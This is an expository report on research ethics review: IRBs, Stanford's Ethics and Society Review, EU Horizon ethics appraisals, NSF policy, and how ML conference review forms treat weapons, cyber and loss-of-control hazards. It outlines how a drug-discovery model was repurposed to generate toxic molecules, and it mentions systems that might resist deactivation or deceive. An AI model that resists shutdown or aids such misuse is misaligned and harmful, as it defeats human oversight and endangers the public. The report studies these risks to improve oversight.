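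The absence of a board's approval is also hard to interpret. According to Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?*, a 2021 study of research using Reddit data found that only 13.9% of the papers mentioned an IRB or anything similar, but many of the rest may have been exempt. Approval doesn't rule out harm, either. The same article describes a British team that had ethical approval but retracted its paper after the work distressed the community it had studied.

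### How well boards do their own job

There is less evidence that IRBs work than their legal standing suggests, though machine learning researchers sometimes treat them as the proven model their own field lacks.

Review boards can reach different decisions about the same study. Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006) needed approval for an observational study at 43 clinics of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, and each clinic's board reviewed the same protocol. They had designed the study to qualify for expedited review, in which one or two experienced members decide instead of the full board. Ten boards gave it expedited review, 31 required full review, one exempted it and one rejected it as too risky. Approval took between 52 and 798 days. Most of the changes boards requested were to the wording of the consent form, and two boards insisted on changes that increased the risk to participants.

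This was a single low-risk study two decades ago, so it can't show how boards handle dangerous ones. Since 2020, the Common Rule has also required most American studies at several sites to use a single board. Researchers therefore see fewer contradictory decisions, but the decision may still depend on which board reviews the study.

Nobody seems to have shown how much boards reduce harm to participants. Abbott and Grady (2011) reviewed 43 empirical studies of American IRBs and found plenty of evidence on their structure, workload and inconsistency, but little on how well they protect participants. Testing this well would be difficult because almost all university research on people goes through a board, which leaves no obvious comparison group, and researchers who expect a review may drop their worst ideas before they apply. Scandals like Tuskegee have become rarer since the 1970s, but laws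 and professional norms changed in the same years, so it is hard to tell how much boards contributed.

For *Ethics review, reflective equilibrium and reflexivity*, Morton (2021) observed eight meetings of research ethics committees in England's National Health Service, covering 17 applications, and interviewed members. The members followed the formal principles but relied heavily on emotion, imagination and trust. Judgements about whether to trust the researcher came up 19 times in the material, compared with nine specific references to ethical requirements such as autonomy. One member explained that a blood test makes a baby scream whether it is for treatment or research, so the committee has to ask how many tests are reasonable when the baby gains nothing from them.

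No rulebook specifies that number, and intuition may be a sensible way to find it. Intuition helps less when nobody can picture who a machine learning project might harm. Trusting an applicant also carries a risk, because the committee then has less reason to check whether the plan later changes.

Checks on the boards themselves are also weak. The federal Office for Human Research Protections oversees them but rarely takes enforcement action, according to the campaign group Public Citizen. In 2025, the group warned that government cuts were putting this oversight at risk.

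Aucouturier and Grinbaum (2025) report in *Training Bioethics Professionals in AI Ethics* that ethics committee members across Europe and elsewhere doubt their ability to assess AI projects. According to the paper, committees tend to concentrate on consent and privacy, and don't systematically examine questions such as bias, overreliance on a system or AI-related biosafety. Members who don't understand the technology may overestimate a problem as easily as they miss one. Aucouturier and Grinbaum also think one review before the start is not enough for many AI projects, because problems often appear only during development. They would like committees to include AI specialists who stay in touch with the project team, but warn that committees without extra resources could review everything less well.

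Aucouturier and Grinbaum have developed a three-hour course and tried it with ethics committee members in France and South Africa. One exercise is about a model that predicts how viruses mutate and simulates variants that don't exist yet. The most serious risk is that someone could use the model's output to make a weapon. An American board would probably set aside this kind of risk as a long-range effect. Committee members liked the detailed checklist that came with the course, but Aucouturier and Grinbaum report no test of whether participants reviewed real projects better afterwards.

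Individual universities can expand what their boards review without new regulation. The University of Washington has reinterpreted the definition of a human subject so that its board now reviews some AI research on data stripped of names, because the people in the data might still be identified. Researchers must also submit a supplement on how they will manage the risks of AI. This covers more projects that use personal data, but a model trained on public text would probably still not be reviewed.

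## What did Stanford learn from reviewing proposals before funding them?

Stanford left its IRB's remit unchanged and made a second review a condition of grant funding. The idea grew out of an email about a failed grant application by Debra Satz, a philosopher and dean at Stanford, and Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist. In the email, Satz remarked that IRBs leave out risks to society. In Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, Bernstein explains that the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) is tied to funding because even projects that never go to an IRB need money. In 2020, the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which funds AI research across many departments, agreed to hold back grants until applicants had completed the new review.

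### From statement to money

Applicants attach a page on risks to their proposal. An early version of the instructions, Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, suggests three steps for each risk. Applicants describe what could go wrong once the research leaves the lab, state a principle that anyone in their field should follow to prevent it, and say how their project will apply the principle. If employers might use a sensing algorithm for surveillance, for example, the principle could be that the people being sensed should have control, and the team could promise to keep all data on the user's device. Bernstein and colleagues added the part about prevention because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue it was unlikely.

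HAI judges the proposals on merit and forwards to the panel only those it would like to fund. The panel therefore has much less to read, but most applicants get no feedback from it on their statements. In the round HAI announced in April 2026, 29 of the 272 competing teams received grants, according to Stanford HAI's *Collaborative Coding, Better Scaling, Health Tracking* (2026).

At least two members of a faculty panel read each forwarded proposal, one from a field close to the project and one from a different field. The first panels included philosophers, historians, sociologists, doctors and computer scientists. Each panellist writes comments and scores the proposal from 1 (no concern) to 5 (very concerned). The panel meets to discuss the proposals with the highest scores and decides which teams must respond. Applicants receive the comments but not the scores or the panellists' names.

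The panel approves proposals that raise little concern right away. The other teams reply in writing to the panel's concerns. After the panellists read the reply, a chair answers for them, or arranges a meeting if the two sides aren't moving toward agreement. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* reports that this stage takes one to two weeks. The teams' replies are added to their original statements and can include commitments to specific safeguards.

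The ESR then sends HAI its recommendation, and HAI releases the money. HAI makes the final decision and settles cases where the researchers and the panel can't agree. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, a call for one-year projects costing up to $75,000, lists the recommendation among the selection criteria.

Bernstein and colleagues argue that the process doesn't threaten academic freedom, because researchers can still look for money elsewhere. For the same reason, a dangerous project could still go ahead even if a negative recommendation kept HAI from paying for it.

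### What satisfied the panel

One of the larger proposals was for AI tutoring systems. The panel worried that software rewarded for keeping students engaged might learn to focus on those who were easiest to engage and neglect those most likely to drop out, who are often poor. It also asked whose data the team would collect and whether schools would use the systems to replace teachers. The researchers promised to design the systems for classrooms with a teacher present, test them on diverse groups and consult experts on educational equity throughout.

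The panel accepted a weaker commitment from a team developing a way to sense stress at work. The researchers had mentioned oppressive employers and repressive governments, but promised only to take privacy seriously. When the panel asked for specific design features, they explained how they would protect their data, but not what they would do early on about the risks that could arise once someone commercialised the technology. They finally committed to describing the privacy-preserving parts of their design, and why these matter, in every paper from the project. Other developers may follow their example and protect privacy, but an employer who wants to monitor staff has no reason to do so.

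A third team planned to build models that interpret remote sensing data, such as satellite images, for sustainability work. It conceded that authoritarian states could use such models for surveillance, but argued that these states could already build their own. The panellists objected that this was an assumption, and that naming a malicious use does nothing to prevent it. But they didn't ask the team to reply, so the project could go ahead without answering the objection.

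### The first-year evaluation

In its first year, the ESR reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It asked all six large teams and ten of the seed teams to respond to its concerns and revise their plans where necessary, three of them more than once. It eventually supported every proposal, although at least one panellist had wanted to veto several. We can't tell from the approval rate whether the panel fixed every risky plan or was reluctant to refuse colleagues.

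Bernstein and colleagues therefore surveyed the seed-grant researchers. People from 23 of the 35 projects answered, and 58% of them said the process had influenced the design of their research. This appears to be 15 of 26 respondents. Five of those 15 agreed only "somewhat", and without them the share would be 38%. With so few answers, the 95% confidence interval for the 58% figure runs from 37% to 77%.

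Among respondents whom the panel had asked to revise, the share was 67% (four of six). The Stanford Daily, the student newspaper, later reported this figure as if it described all 16 teams that had to revise. But the survey didn't include the six large grants, where the panel had intervened most.

In interviews with 16 researchers from 15 projects, four could name a concrete change. One team working on sensors in buildings was considering making privacy its main research question after a "pretty strong reaction" from the panel. Another researcher changed how the project engaged with local experts, and a third changed its approach to privacy and dual use. Six others said it was too early to name a change but expected the review to shape their work. Five saw no effect, and one had already collected the data that the panel asked about. A review before funding can still come too late, because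 researchers often apply for money to continue work they have already started.

Four out of 16 is 25%, while Nishi and colleagues found a change to the research in 17% of flagged ICLR papers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Nishi and colleagues compared documents and the Stanford researchers described their own projects. Also, two thirds of the Stanford projects in the interviews had passed without revision, so many of them may have had little to change.

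All of this evidence is self-reported. The interviewers came from outside the ESR and HAI and promised confidentiality, but the researchers were still judging a process that had just recommended them for funding. Nobody had asked them about their plans or attitudes before the review, so there was no baseline. There was also no comparison group, and research plans often change between the application and the first experiment. Some applicants had even chosen the programme because of the ESR, so they were probably more interested in ethics than most researchers. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge the missing baseline and the self-selection. The evaluation is good evidence that researchers tolerate the process, since all respondents would submit to it again (about eight of them only if required), but much weaker evidence that the process reduces harm.

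One engineer's account suggests how the process could help even without much feedback. The engineer's team didn't want to embarrass itself in front of the panel, so it spent two hours thinking of harmful ways to use its technology. Most NeurIPS authors in 2020 spent less time on their broader-impact statements, which they wrote after finishing the research.

Researchers mainly complained that they wanted more help. One in medicine said the panel had raised issues without helping to decide whether the benefits outweighed them. An engineer couldn't tell how serious the panel thought a problem was. The panellists had scored the seriousness of each problem but didn't share the scores. They raised new risks in 26 of the 35 seed projects but offered specific ways to reduce a risk in only six. Bernstein and colleagues admit that panellists tended to act as reviewers when they were supposed to be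 coaches.

### Which risks came up

The next table shows what applicants wrote about in the 35 seed proposals, and what the panellists raised that the statements had not.

| Risk | Raised by applicants | Added by panellists |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data, participants or users | 18 | 6 |
| Matters that belong to an IRB | 14 | 6 |
| Affected people left out of design or deployment | 13 | 8 |
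| Dual use, here meaning use by malicious actors | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society in general | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |
| Privacy beyond the study itself | 4 | 1 |

Applicants mentioned malicious use in 10 of the 35 proposals (29%), about twice the share of 2021 NeurIPS statements that mentioned malicious users. Panellists raised it in eight. If the applicants hadn't mentioned it in any of those eight, they missed it in eight of the 18 proposals where someone raised it. They missed harm to particular groups even more often. This is the best evidence that a panel adds something to a written statement, although it doesn't show that the added risks were serious.

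Many applicants also wrote about the wrong kind of risk. Fourteen discussed matters such as participants' consent, which an IRB would cover anyway. David Magnus, a bioethicist who co-chairs the ESR, recalls a team developing wearable robots that had thought carefully about its volunteers' safety but not at all about later users' privacy. Researchers seem to have learned from IRBs what to write on an ethics form.

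By November 2024, the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals for AI research worth over $67 million. Stanford HAI (2024) published the most common risks in a submission to the US National Science Foundation, which was consulting on research ethics:

| Risk | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| Bias | 80% |
| Motivated misuse | 61% |
| Worsened inequities | 60% |
| Erosion of privacy | 45% |
| Errors or malfunctions of the tool | 34% |
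| Exclusion of affected communities | 26% |
| User error | 23% |

The list covers only the most common risks, so a risk could have come up in a fifth of the projects without appearing on it. It has no entry for misalignment or for AI systems that escape human control. The nearest entry is malfunction, which suggests a tool that fails at its task rather than one that competently pursues the wrong goal. Weapons aren't listed separately either, though they could count as motivated misuse, which would put a chemical weapon in the same category as a fake product review. Unemployment and environmental damage are also missing.

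The kinds of projects proposed could explain the gap. A seed grant of $75,000 doesn't pay for training a leading model, and many of the proposals concern tools for hospitals or schools, where bias is an obvious problem. The gap isn't necessarily a sign that the panel has a blind spot, though people who worry most about loss of control might take it as one.

The instructions may also contribute. Stanford compiled its list of example risks from those that earlier applicants and panellists had raised, then gave the list to new applicants. The early version lists unrepresentative data, excluded stakeholders, dual use and harm to particular groups. Applicants who work through such a list will raise the same risks, which will then look common again the next year, and there is no obvious way for a risk that nobody raised at the start to be added.

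### A model that predicts toxicity

The example risks in the ESR's instructions can also help applicants notice a serious risk in their own project. One team proposed an algorithm to predict how toxic new chemicals would be. Such a model helps chemists discard dangerous compounds early, but anyone can reverse the ranking to look for poisons. The researchers noticed this themselves while working through the examples. They offered to publicise the tool's intended uses and to set up oversight of how people used it.

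The panel asked for more extensive safeguards because the tool would be so attractive to malicious users. A notice about intended use doesn't deter someone looking for a poison. Monitoring can help while the model runs on the team's own computers, but not after someone has downloaded a copy.

Other researchers demonstrated the danger in 2022, when they reported that they had repurposed a drug discovery system to generate more than 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours, according to Stanford HAI's *Managing Risks in AI-Powered Biomedical Research* (2025).

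The Stanford team consulted federal policymakers, people in industry and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. It then voluntarily went back to the ESR for advice, but the ESR had no ready answer. Magnus says researchers had been asking how to reduce the potential for misuse but "had no idea of what to do".

Artem Trotsyuk, a fellow in biomedical ethics at Stanford, published a framework for such cases with Magnus and others in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2024. It covers three areas. In drug and chemical discovery, someone could use a model to create toxic agents or bioweapons. Synthetic data, which researchers generate to protect patients' privacy or to fill gaps in real records, could produce fake or misleading results. Ambient intelligence, which monitors patients through passive sensors, could enable surveillance.

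Trotsyuk and colleagues recommend building safeguards into the models, such as restricted access, audits of the underlying data for bias, and transparency about how the models work and what data they learned from. They also want researchers to reassess the risks and consult others throughout a project, and they suggest protocols for stopping work whose risks outweigh its benefits. For the toxicity model, restricted access matters most, because a bias audit wouldn't stop someone from using it to poison people, and transparency could even help them.

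The case shows the ESR at its best, because the researchers recognised a hazard before building anything and experts from another field told them that their first answer wasn't good enough. It also shows that guidance can be slow to follow. The team's search for guidance had led to a published warning by 2022, but the framework didn't come out until 2024, and HAI's current seed grants last one year. It isn't clear from Stanford's accounts which safeguards the team finally adopted or whether it released the model.

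In the neighbouring field of biological AI, fewer than 1.5% of more than 1,100 models had any protection against misuse, according to an analysis cited in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (2026). The paper also notes that the debate has centred on testing models and building safeguards into them, both of which happen only after a model exists.

### Copies, scale and promises

Outsiders have recommended the ESR more often than they have copied it. *Vulnerability in research ethics* cites it when urging funders to require ethical reflection in proposals and final reports. Participants in a dialogue summarised by the Rockefeller Foundation called for institutional experiments with rigorous evaluation and named the ESR as an example, although its evaluation was a survey without a comparison group. Stanford University's *Embedding Ethics in Learning and Innovation* (2023) reports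 that several major technology companies, which it does not name, were using the ESR as a model, and that the European Commission's ethics service was among the organisations learning about it. Other Stanford programmes were also exploring it, and some researchers had voluntarily asked the panel for advice. But no other university seems to have published results from a review of this kind.

The process takes a lot of faculty time. In the first year, about 15 panellists shared 41 proposals, or five or six each if two people read every proposal. At that rate, 400 proposals would take nearly 150 panellists. Bernstein and colleagues thought staff or junior researchers could screen out about half the proposals first, since many pose no substantial risk. Magnus called scale the biggest challenge. The ESR has since handled roughly 30 AI proposals a year, judging by the 2024 total, so it has not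 yet had to solve this problem for HAI.

Nobody seems to have published a later evaluation or checked whether researchers kept their promises. Bernstein and colleagues planned to revisit each project through its annual grant report and were arranging for teams to send an update on their ESR statement. In its 2026 call, HAI asks for a final report on findings, impact, future plans and publications, but doesn't mention the safeguards a team promised. Checking whether teams kept their promises would be easier than tracing rejected conference papers, because the ESR already has the original plan, the panel's objections and the team's written commitments. Someone would only have to compare these with what the team later published and released.

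## What do public funders' ethics appraisals find?

Stanford's panel reviews about thirty AI proposals a year. The European Union checks every proposal, in any field of science, that its main research programme shortlists for funding. Researchers have published results for thousands of these proposals.

### From self-assessment to signed grant

Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, requires applicants to identify all foreseeable ethics issues in a project's objectives, implementation and "likely impact" (Fernandez-Ranada, 2026, *Ethics Appraisal Procedure*, a briefing on the current rules). Applicants must therefore identify downstream risks, which an American IRB must largely ignore.

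Applicants to Horizon Europe first answer yes-or-no questions in nine categories: human embryos and embryonic stem cells, human participants, human cells and tissues, personal data, animals, work outside the EU, environment and safety, AI, and other issues. If they answer "yes" to any question, they must explain how they will deal with the issue. They have about 5,000 characters per section and can attach an annex, according to the University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026).

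Scientific evaluators then rank the proposals. The European Commission's *Standard briefing slides for experts* tell them they don't need to comment on ethics. AI is a partial exception. According to *Horizon Europe ethics general* (Karatzas, 2022), the evaluators must judge whether a proposed AI system is technically robust, which includes resistance to attack, general safety and reliability. The ethics experts take that judgement into account, but the evaluators make it while scoring scientific excellence.

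Two outside ethics experts screen shortlisted proposals unless a pre-screening has already cleared them or sent them straight to a full assessment. According to the European Commission's training slides *Ethics in Horizon Europe* (2022), the experts list every ethics issue and decide whether any is serious or complex. If one is, at least four experts carry out a full ethics assessment before the Commission signs the grant. These experts can write requirements into the contract, but they can declare a proposal unacceptable only after assessing it a second time.

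Once a project is running, the official in charge can order an ethics check, with help from one or more experts, or an ethics review by a panel of five. The experts can also require the team to appoint an independent ethics advisor who reports to the funder.

The team building the imagined face generator would have to answer "yes" in the sections on human participants, personal data and AI. It would describe how it recruits raters and how it will keep the model from drawing some ethnic groups badly. Applicants must consider potential misuse in every category, and here that would include impersonation. If the two screening experts found none of these issues serious or complex, the team could receive its grant with no specific conditions on the portraits or the model's release.

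### When an AI project counts as serious

The European Commission introduced the AI category in its ethics appraisal with Horizon Europe. SHERPA, an EU-funded project on the ethics of AI, also recommended this category in its *Ethics by Design*. The Commission's document *The Ethics Appraisal Scheme in Horizon Europe* includes questions about whether the system could stigmatise or discriminate against people, and whether it interacts with, replaces or influences human decision-making.

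The training slides give experts these examples of AI research that raises serious or complex issues:

- surveillance technology that is unnecessary or disproportionate in a democratic society
- social scoring, or automated profiling of behaviour or psychology, that could violate human dignity or lead to discrimination
- systems that could do significant damage to society or the environment, for instance to democracy, the media or the labour market, through their intended applications or "plausible alternative uses"

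The phrase about alternative uses could cover a lot of hazardous research, because it includes uses the team doesn't plan. Experts should also send a proposal to full assessment if its results carry a high risk of misuse and nobody can find an adequate way to contain that risk. The European Commission's guidance for applicants, *Artificial intelligence*, goes further and warns that some aims or system designs may be "inherently problematic" and that the EU could not fund them.

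Some of the gravest misuse falls outside the ethics appraisal. Fernandez-Ranada explains that a separate security screening covers research that criminals or terrorists could adapt, or that could lead to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Ethics experts still assess other kinds of misuse, such as surveillance tools that could curtail civil liberties. This division presumably means that people who know about weapons assess the weapons risks. It also means we can't tell from figures on ethics appraisals how often anyone notices a weapons risk.

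The guidance on AI has changed little since July 2021, the date of the self-assessment guide that Fernandez-Ranada was still using in March 2026. The advice on AI dealt with bias and accessible design, and recommended "ethics by design", in which developers build ethical requirements into each phase of their work. Another slide on AI has the words "Coming up", so new guidance may follow. The University of Ljubljana advises its researchers that AI applications "involving human-machine cooperation" are an example of a serious or complex issue, a description that, taken literally, would cover most chatbots.

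The Eureka network's Eurostars programme funds research by small companies. Eureka added information on the EU AI Act to its ethics self-assessment instructions in 2023 and again in 2025, according to the version history in *How to complete ethics self assessment* (2026).

### What applicants missed under Horizon 2020

The detailed evidence on what experts find comes from Horizon 2020, which ran from 2014 to 2020, before the AI category existed. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* (Buljan, Pina and Marušić, 2021) compared the issues applicants declared with those ethics experts identified in the same proposals. The data came from two highly competitive schemes: the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, which fund training and mobility for researchers, and the European Research Council (ERC), which funds projects led by individual scientists.

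| Field | Issues from applicants | Issues from experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 3,719 | 7,652 | 2.1 |
| Social sciences and humanities | 2,916 | 6,055 | 2.1 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 1,367 | 4,576 | 3.3 |
| All fields | 8,002 | 18,283 | 2.3 |

Most machine learning would fall under physical sciences and engineering, but so do chemistry, physics and environmental science, and the study doesn't separate them. Across all fields, the gaps were widest for environment, health and safety and for work with countries outside the EU. These issues often involve permits and other legal documents, which researchers may not think of as ethics. Buljan and colleagues also suggest that engineers may not realise that testing a prototype or a piece of software on people requires them to consider ethics. The threefold gap therefore probably mostly reflects conduct risk, and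 it doesn't show that experts foresaw dangerous uses that engineers had missed.

The study also makes applicants look worse than they were. It covers only the 4,936 proposals that experts cleared on conditions, out of 8,482 that had scored well enough scientifically to be in line for funding. The abstract gives the number covered as 3,546, which is the number of proposals left out. Most of those presumably either raised no ethics issues or dealt with them properly, so the comparison omits many applicants who did well. The study also treats the experts' lists as correct. No second group of experts reviewed the same proposals, and they might have disagreed with the first, as ethics reviewers at NeurIPS sometimes did with each other.

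*Ethics appraisal procedure in 79,670 Marie Skłodowska-Curie proposals* (De Waele, Wizel and colleagues, 2021) allows a fairer estimate because its sample is broader, with applications from all seven years of Horizon 2020. Experts screened only the 14,724 applications with the best scientific scores. The next table regroups the outcomes by what applicants had declared, leaving out 2,359 proposals with incomplete data.

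| Applicants declared | Cleared outright | Cleared on conditions | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No issue (6,240) | 3,519 (56%) | 2,721 (44%) | 0 |
| At least one issue (6,125) | 570 (9%) | 5,554 (91%) | 1 |

Experts thus agreed with 56% of the applicants who had declared nothing and attached conditions to the other 44%. That 44% still represents a lot of missed issues, though a condition could be as minor as a request for a missing document. The table also suggests that adding the cleared proposals to Buljan and colleagues' count would not change their ratio much, because most of those proposals had no declared issue to add to either side. However, their sample does not show how many applicants assessed their proposals correctly.

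Applicants sometimes declared too many ethics issues. For example, they ticked "animals" more often than the experts did, perhaps because they were reusing tissue or published data from experiments that other committees had already approved.

Experts rarely raised misuse. Of roughly 27,000 flags over the seven years, a quarter concerned personal data, 195 (0.7%) concerned misuse and 163 (0.6%) concerned dual use, here meaning military as well as civil use. But at Stanford, misuse came up in most AI projects. Much of that difference must come from the kinds of projects reviewed, since the European scheme also funds historians and botanists. The definitions differ too, because the European category was meant to cover misuse for purposes such as terrorism.

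De Waele and colleagues thought that personal data took up too much of the experts' effort and led to "overkill" in their demands. They proposed leaving most data protection questions to specialists in data protection law. This would give ethics experts more time for other risks, although they might not spend it on misuse.

Neither study found much sign that applicants were learning. Buljan and colleagues report that the typical number of issues per proposal stayed the same from year to year, and conclude that applicants didn't get better at spotting them. But many applicants were new each year, so this is a poor test of whether applicants learn from an appraisal.

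### From requirements to flags

De Waele and colleagues found one refusal on ethical grounds among the 14,724 screened proposals. The true number may be higher, because their data don't clearly show which proposals went on to a full assessment. EU rules also exclude some research before the ethics experts see it. Horizon Europe, for example, doesn't fund reproductive cloning or military projects. Still, the appraisal almost never stopped a project in this scheme, so if it reduced harm, it did so mainly through conditions, which experts attached to two thirds of the screened proposals with complete data.

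Those conditions were contractual obligations. An ERC project in Buljan and colleagues' sample typically had eight, and its team had to meet about three quarters of them before signing the grant. Marie Skłodowska-Curie researchers could meet nearly all of theirs after signing. Experts recommended follow-up ethics checks during the project for only 458 of the 14,724 proposals (3.1%), and De Waele and colleagues couldn't determine how many of these checks took place or what they found.

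Horizon Europe removed most of the conditions. Screening experts now flag an issue and leave the team to handle it under national and European law. When they clear a proposal, they cannot add comments or recommendations to their report, except on a few matters such as the duties of an ethics advisor. The training slides describe the approach as "trust-based & risk-based". Only a full assessment can now produce detailed requirements, although screening experts can still require an advisor or a later check.

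The project description becomes part of the grant agreement, so a safeguard that a team promises there is a contractual duty. That is a stronger commitment than a concession in a conference rebuttal. But the value of the duty depends on the quality of the team's own description, and someone has to check that the team fulfils it.

The change greatly increased the share of projects cleared without ethics conditions. According to the European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Horizon Europe Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025), 90.6% of 14,969 funded projects were cleared without conditions, compared with 44% under Horizon 2020. The other 1,406 received conditions. Experts can now clear a proposal that would previously have come with requirements, so the rise doesn't mean that proposals became safer.

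Nobody knows whether the lighter procedure leads to more harm. The European Commission admits that it can't assess the quality of the appraisals because it doesn't monitor them. It says it has not heard of any increase in incidents. That might be reassuring about injuries to participants, but the Commission would be unlikely to hear if someone misused a published model years later. It also has no estimate of how much work the appraisal creates for applicants, so it can't weigh the effort saved against any protection lost.

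The Commission doesn't seem to have published how often experts flag the AI category or send AI proposals to full assessment. Its evaluation reports that 12–17% of Horizon Europe projects use or develop AI, which would be about 1,800 to 2,500 of the 14,969. If experts attached conditions to these at the average rate, about 170 to 240 AI projects would have received any. The real number could be well below that because many projects use AI only as a tool, or well above it because projects that develop AI may raise harder questions than the average proposal.

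### The US National Science Foundation and the question about harms

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic research in computing, judges proposals on intellectual merit and broader impacts. Under the broader-impacts criterion, applicants describe how their research could benefit society, and they can do so without mentioning any harms. The criterion differs in this way from the similarly named broader-impact statement at NeurIPS.

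Congress tried to add the missing question in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The Act, available in the government archive govinfo, gave NSF's director 24 months to require that proposals include ethical and societal considerations where these apply. Applicants could describe "readily foreseeable or quantifiable risks to society", including those from technologies that their research could enable. The director was to consider the answers when awarding grants, but only as far as the director thought necessary. In a later clause, reproduced in FindLaw's *42 U.S.C. § 19052. Research ethics*, Congress asked NSF to encourage researchers to update the risks and benefits in their annual reports.

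NSF's deadline for implementing Section 10343 of the CHIPS and Science Act passed on 9 August 2024. Eighteen days later, NSF asked the public how to implement it, in the *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343* (2024). The request contained seven questions, according to Social Science Space's *NSF Seeks Input on Research Ethics* (2024), and covered safety and security as well as ethics.

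The replies to NSF's request for information differed. Waeiss, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics*, drew on their experience of running Stanford's review and urged NSF to make ethical reflection part of its grantmaking. FASEB (2024), a federation of American biology societies, preferred to expand the training in responsible conduct that many researchers already take. COGR, an association of research institutions, wanted NSF to take stock of existing rules first (*Response to NSF RFI on CHIPS and Science Act, Section 10343*, 2024).

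Guston (2025), in *NSF CHIPS and Science Act Request for Information Response*, objected to the wording of the law itself. He argued that a rule about foreseeable or quantifiable risks can't manage emerging technologies, because nobody has data yet on how they affect society. He wanted researchers to treat anticipation as a systematic inquiry in its own right. His objection matters for hazardous AI research, where there is no record of the worst outcomes from which to calculate their probability. But a duty to consider risks that nobody can yet foresee gives applicants little idea of what to write, and the British nanoscientists felt out of their depth when asked for less.

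The consultation seems to have changed little. The National Science Board, which sets NSF's policies, published its own review of the criteria, *Policy Recommendations* (2025). It would keep both criteria and rename broader impacts "Societal Benefits", which would leave even less room to consider harms. The board's survey of NSF staff also suggests that a question about harms would carry limited weight under that heading. Of those who answered, 61% gave more weight to intellectual merit and 5% to broader impacts. Only 53% found it clear how to assess broader impacts, compared with 96% for intellectual merit.

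NSF prepared a new guide for applicants but postponed it because of an executive order on federal grants, according to Health Research, Inc.'s *NSF Policy Notice* (2026). NSF amended the old guide instead. Under its *PAPPG 24-1 Supplement 1*, researchers must share all the data behind a publication when it appears, and justify any exception. This helps others check the results, but a team that wants to withhold data because someone could misuse them has to make the case for doing so.

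In July 2026, NSF released a draft of a completely revised guide. *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026) highlights the changes that matter most to researchers, which don't include a requirement to discuss ethical or societal risks. The draft tightens the rules on foreign funding and recruitment, and replaces the term "Dual Use Research of Concern" with "Dangerous Gain of Function", a term for experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. More than four years after Congress passed the law, NSF still doesn't seem to require applicants in general to say what harm their research could do.

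## Do reviewers recognise dangerous capabilities and misaligned systems as risks?

The European Commission sends research that could help make weapons to a separate security screening, but machine learning conferences have none. If a paper could help someone build a weapon or break into computers, or describes a system that might resist its operators, a technical reviewer has to notice the hazard and then find a box on the review form that fits it.

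### What the written criteria name

The table compares the three conferences' codes, guidelines and review forms. The NeurIPS column combines the 2026 code and form with the 2023 and 2024 reviewer guidelines.

| Hazard | NeurIPS | ICLR | ICML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Refuses work whose main goal is deadlier weapons; other cases fit "safety and security" | No mention; authors must justify any intended harm | An example under "human rights concerns"; authors should discuss the risks |
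| Cyberattack | Authors should guard against security holes their application may open, and follow the owner's disclosure procedure when they expose a flaw | Part of a box for privacy, security and safety | "Privacy and security", with personal data as the example |
| Accidents | "Safety and security" | Research should minimise threats to health and safety | No category |
| Surveillance | On the form, under human rights | No mention; a general duty to respect privacy | Some kinds, through the EU AI Act's list of banned systems |
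| Loss of human control | No category | No category; authors should analyse "emergent properties" | No category |

The NeurIPS ban on weapons research depends on the paper's primary goal, so a better navigation method for drones would pass even if an army wanted to use it. ICML has no such ban but asks for a thoughtful discussion. The organisers of the AI for Peace Workshop at ICLR complain that the main machine learning conferences have no formal place for researchers to discuss the weaponisation of their work.

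"Security" means different things at different conferences. The wording at NeurIPS fits a chatbot that leaks passwords better than an agent that finds flaws in other people's software. NeurIPS also prohibits circulating research that "builds upon or facilitates illegal activity". Taken literally, this would bar much of the research on computer attacks. The organisers can't mean it literally, because in their 2023 guidelines they expect anyone who publishes a new attack to offer defences with it.

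Of the conferences, NeurIPS comes closest to addressing loss of control, in a passage on "Governable AI" in those same 2023 guidelines. NeurIPS asks whether people can "disengage or deactivate" a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways, and whether authors have considered if their work promotes deception. The deactivation wording is nearly identical to a principle the US Department of Defense adopted for its own AI in 2020. It suits a deployed system with an off switch better than a training method that might produce a system inclined to avoid being switched off. The 2026 code and review form don't repeat it.

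For misalignment, the closest box at NeurIPS is again "safety and security". The options at ICLR include "potentially harmful insights, methodologies and applications". ICML (2026) asks which expertise an ethics reviewer should have, and the best fit might be "Other", but the organisers can't tell from that answer whom to look for.

Anyone can still raise a concern that has no category, but some of the rules discourage it. ICML tells authors they need not fully address speculative uses of general-purpose methods. In 2023, ICLR's chairs screened out concerns about bias in undeployed models, and almost every concern about loss of control would fail the same test. However, a separate ICLR rule sent "tricky" concerns to the ethics committee.

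On the 2026 form, NeurIPS also tells reviewers that requesting an ethics review means the concern would justify rejection if true. A reviewer who thinks a paper on deceptive models is hazardous but should still be published therefore has no reason to request one. As a result, the number of papers flagged can understate how often reviewers recognise a hazard.

### A drug-discovery model turned to poisons

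Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, uses machine learning to look for drugs. Its software proposes molecules and scores them, normally penalising predicted toxicity. The company's researchers rewarded toxicity instead, and in six hours the software generated the 40,000 candidates that later worried Stanford's bioethicists. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* reports that the output included the nerve agent VX and thousands of similar structures that the model predicted to be even more toxic.

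Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) write in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* that they had never thought about how their work could be misused before the organisers of a Swiss arms control conference invited their company to speak. The invitation prompted them to consider the risk, rather than a journal reviewer or an ethics committee.

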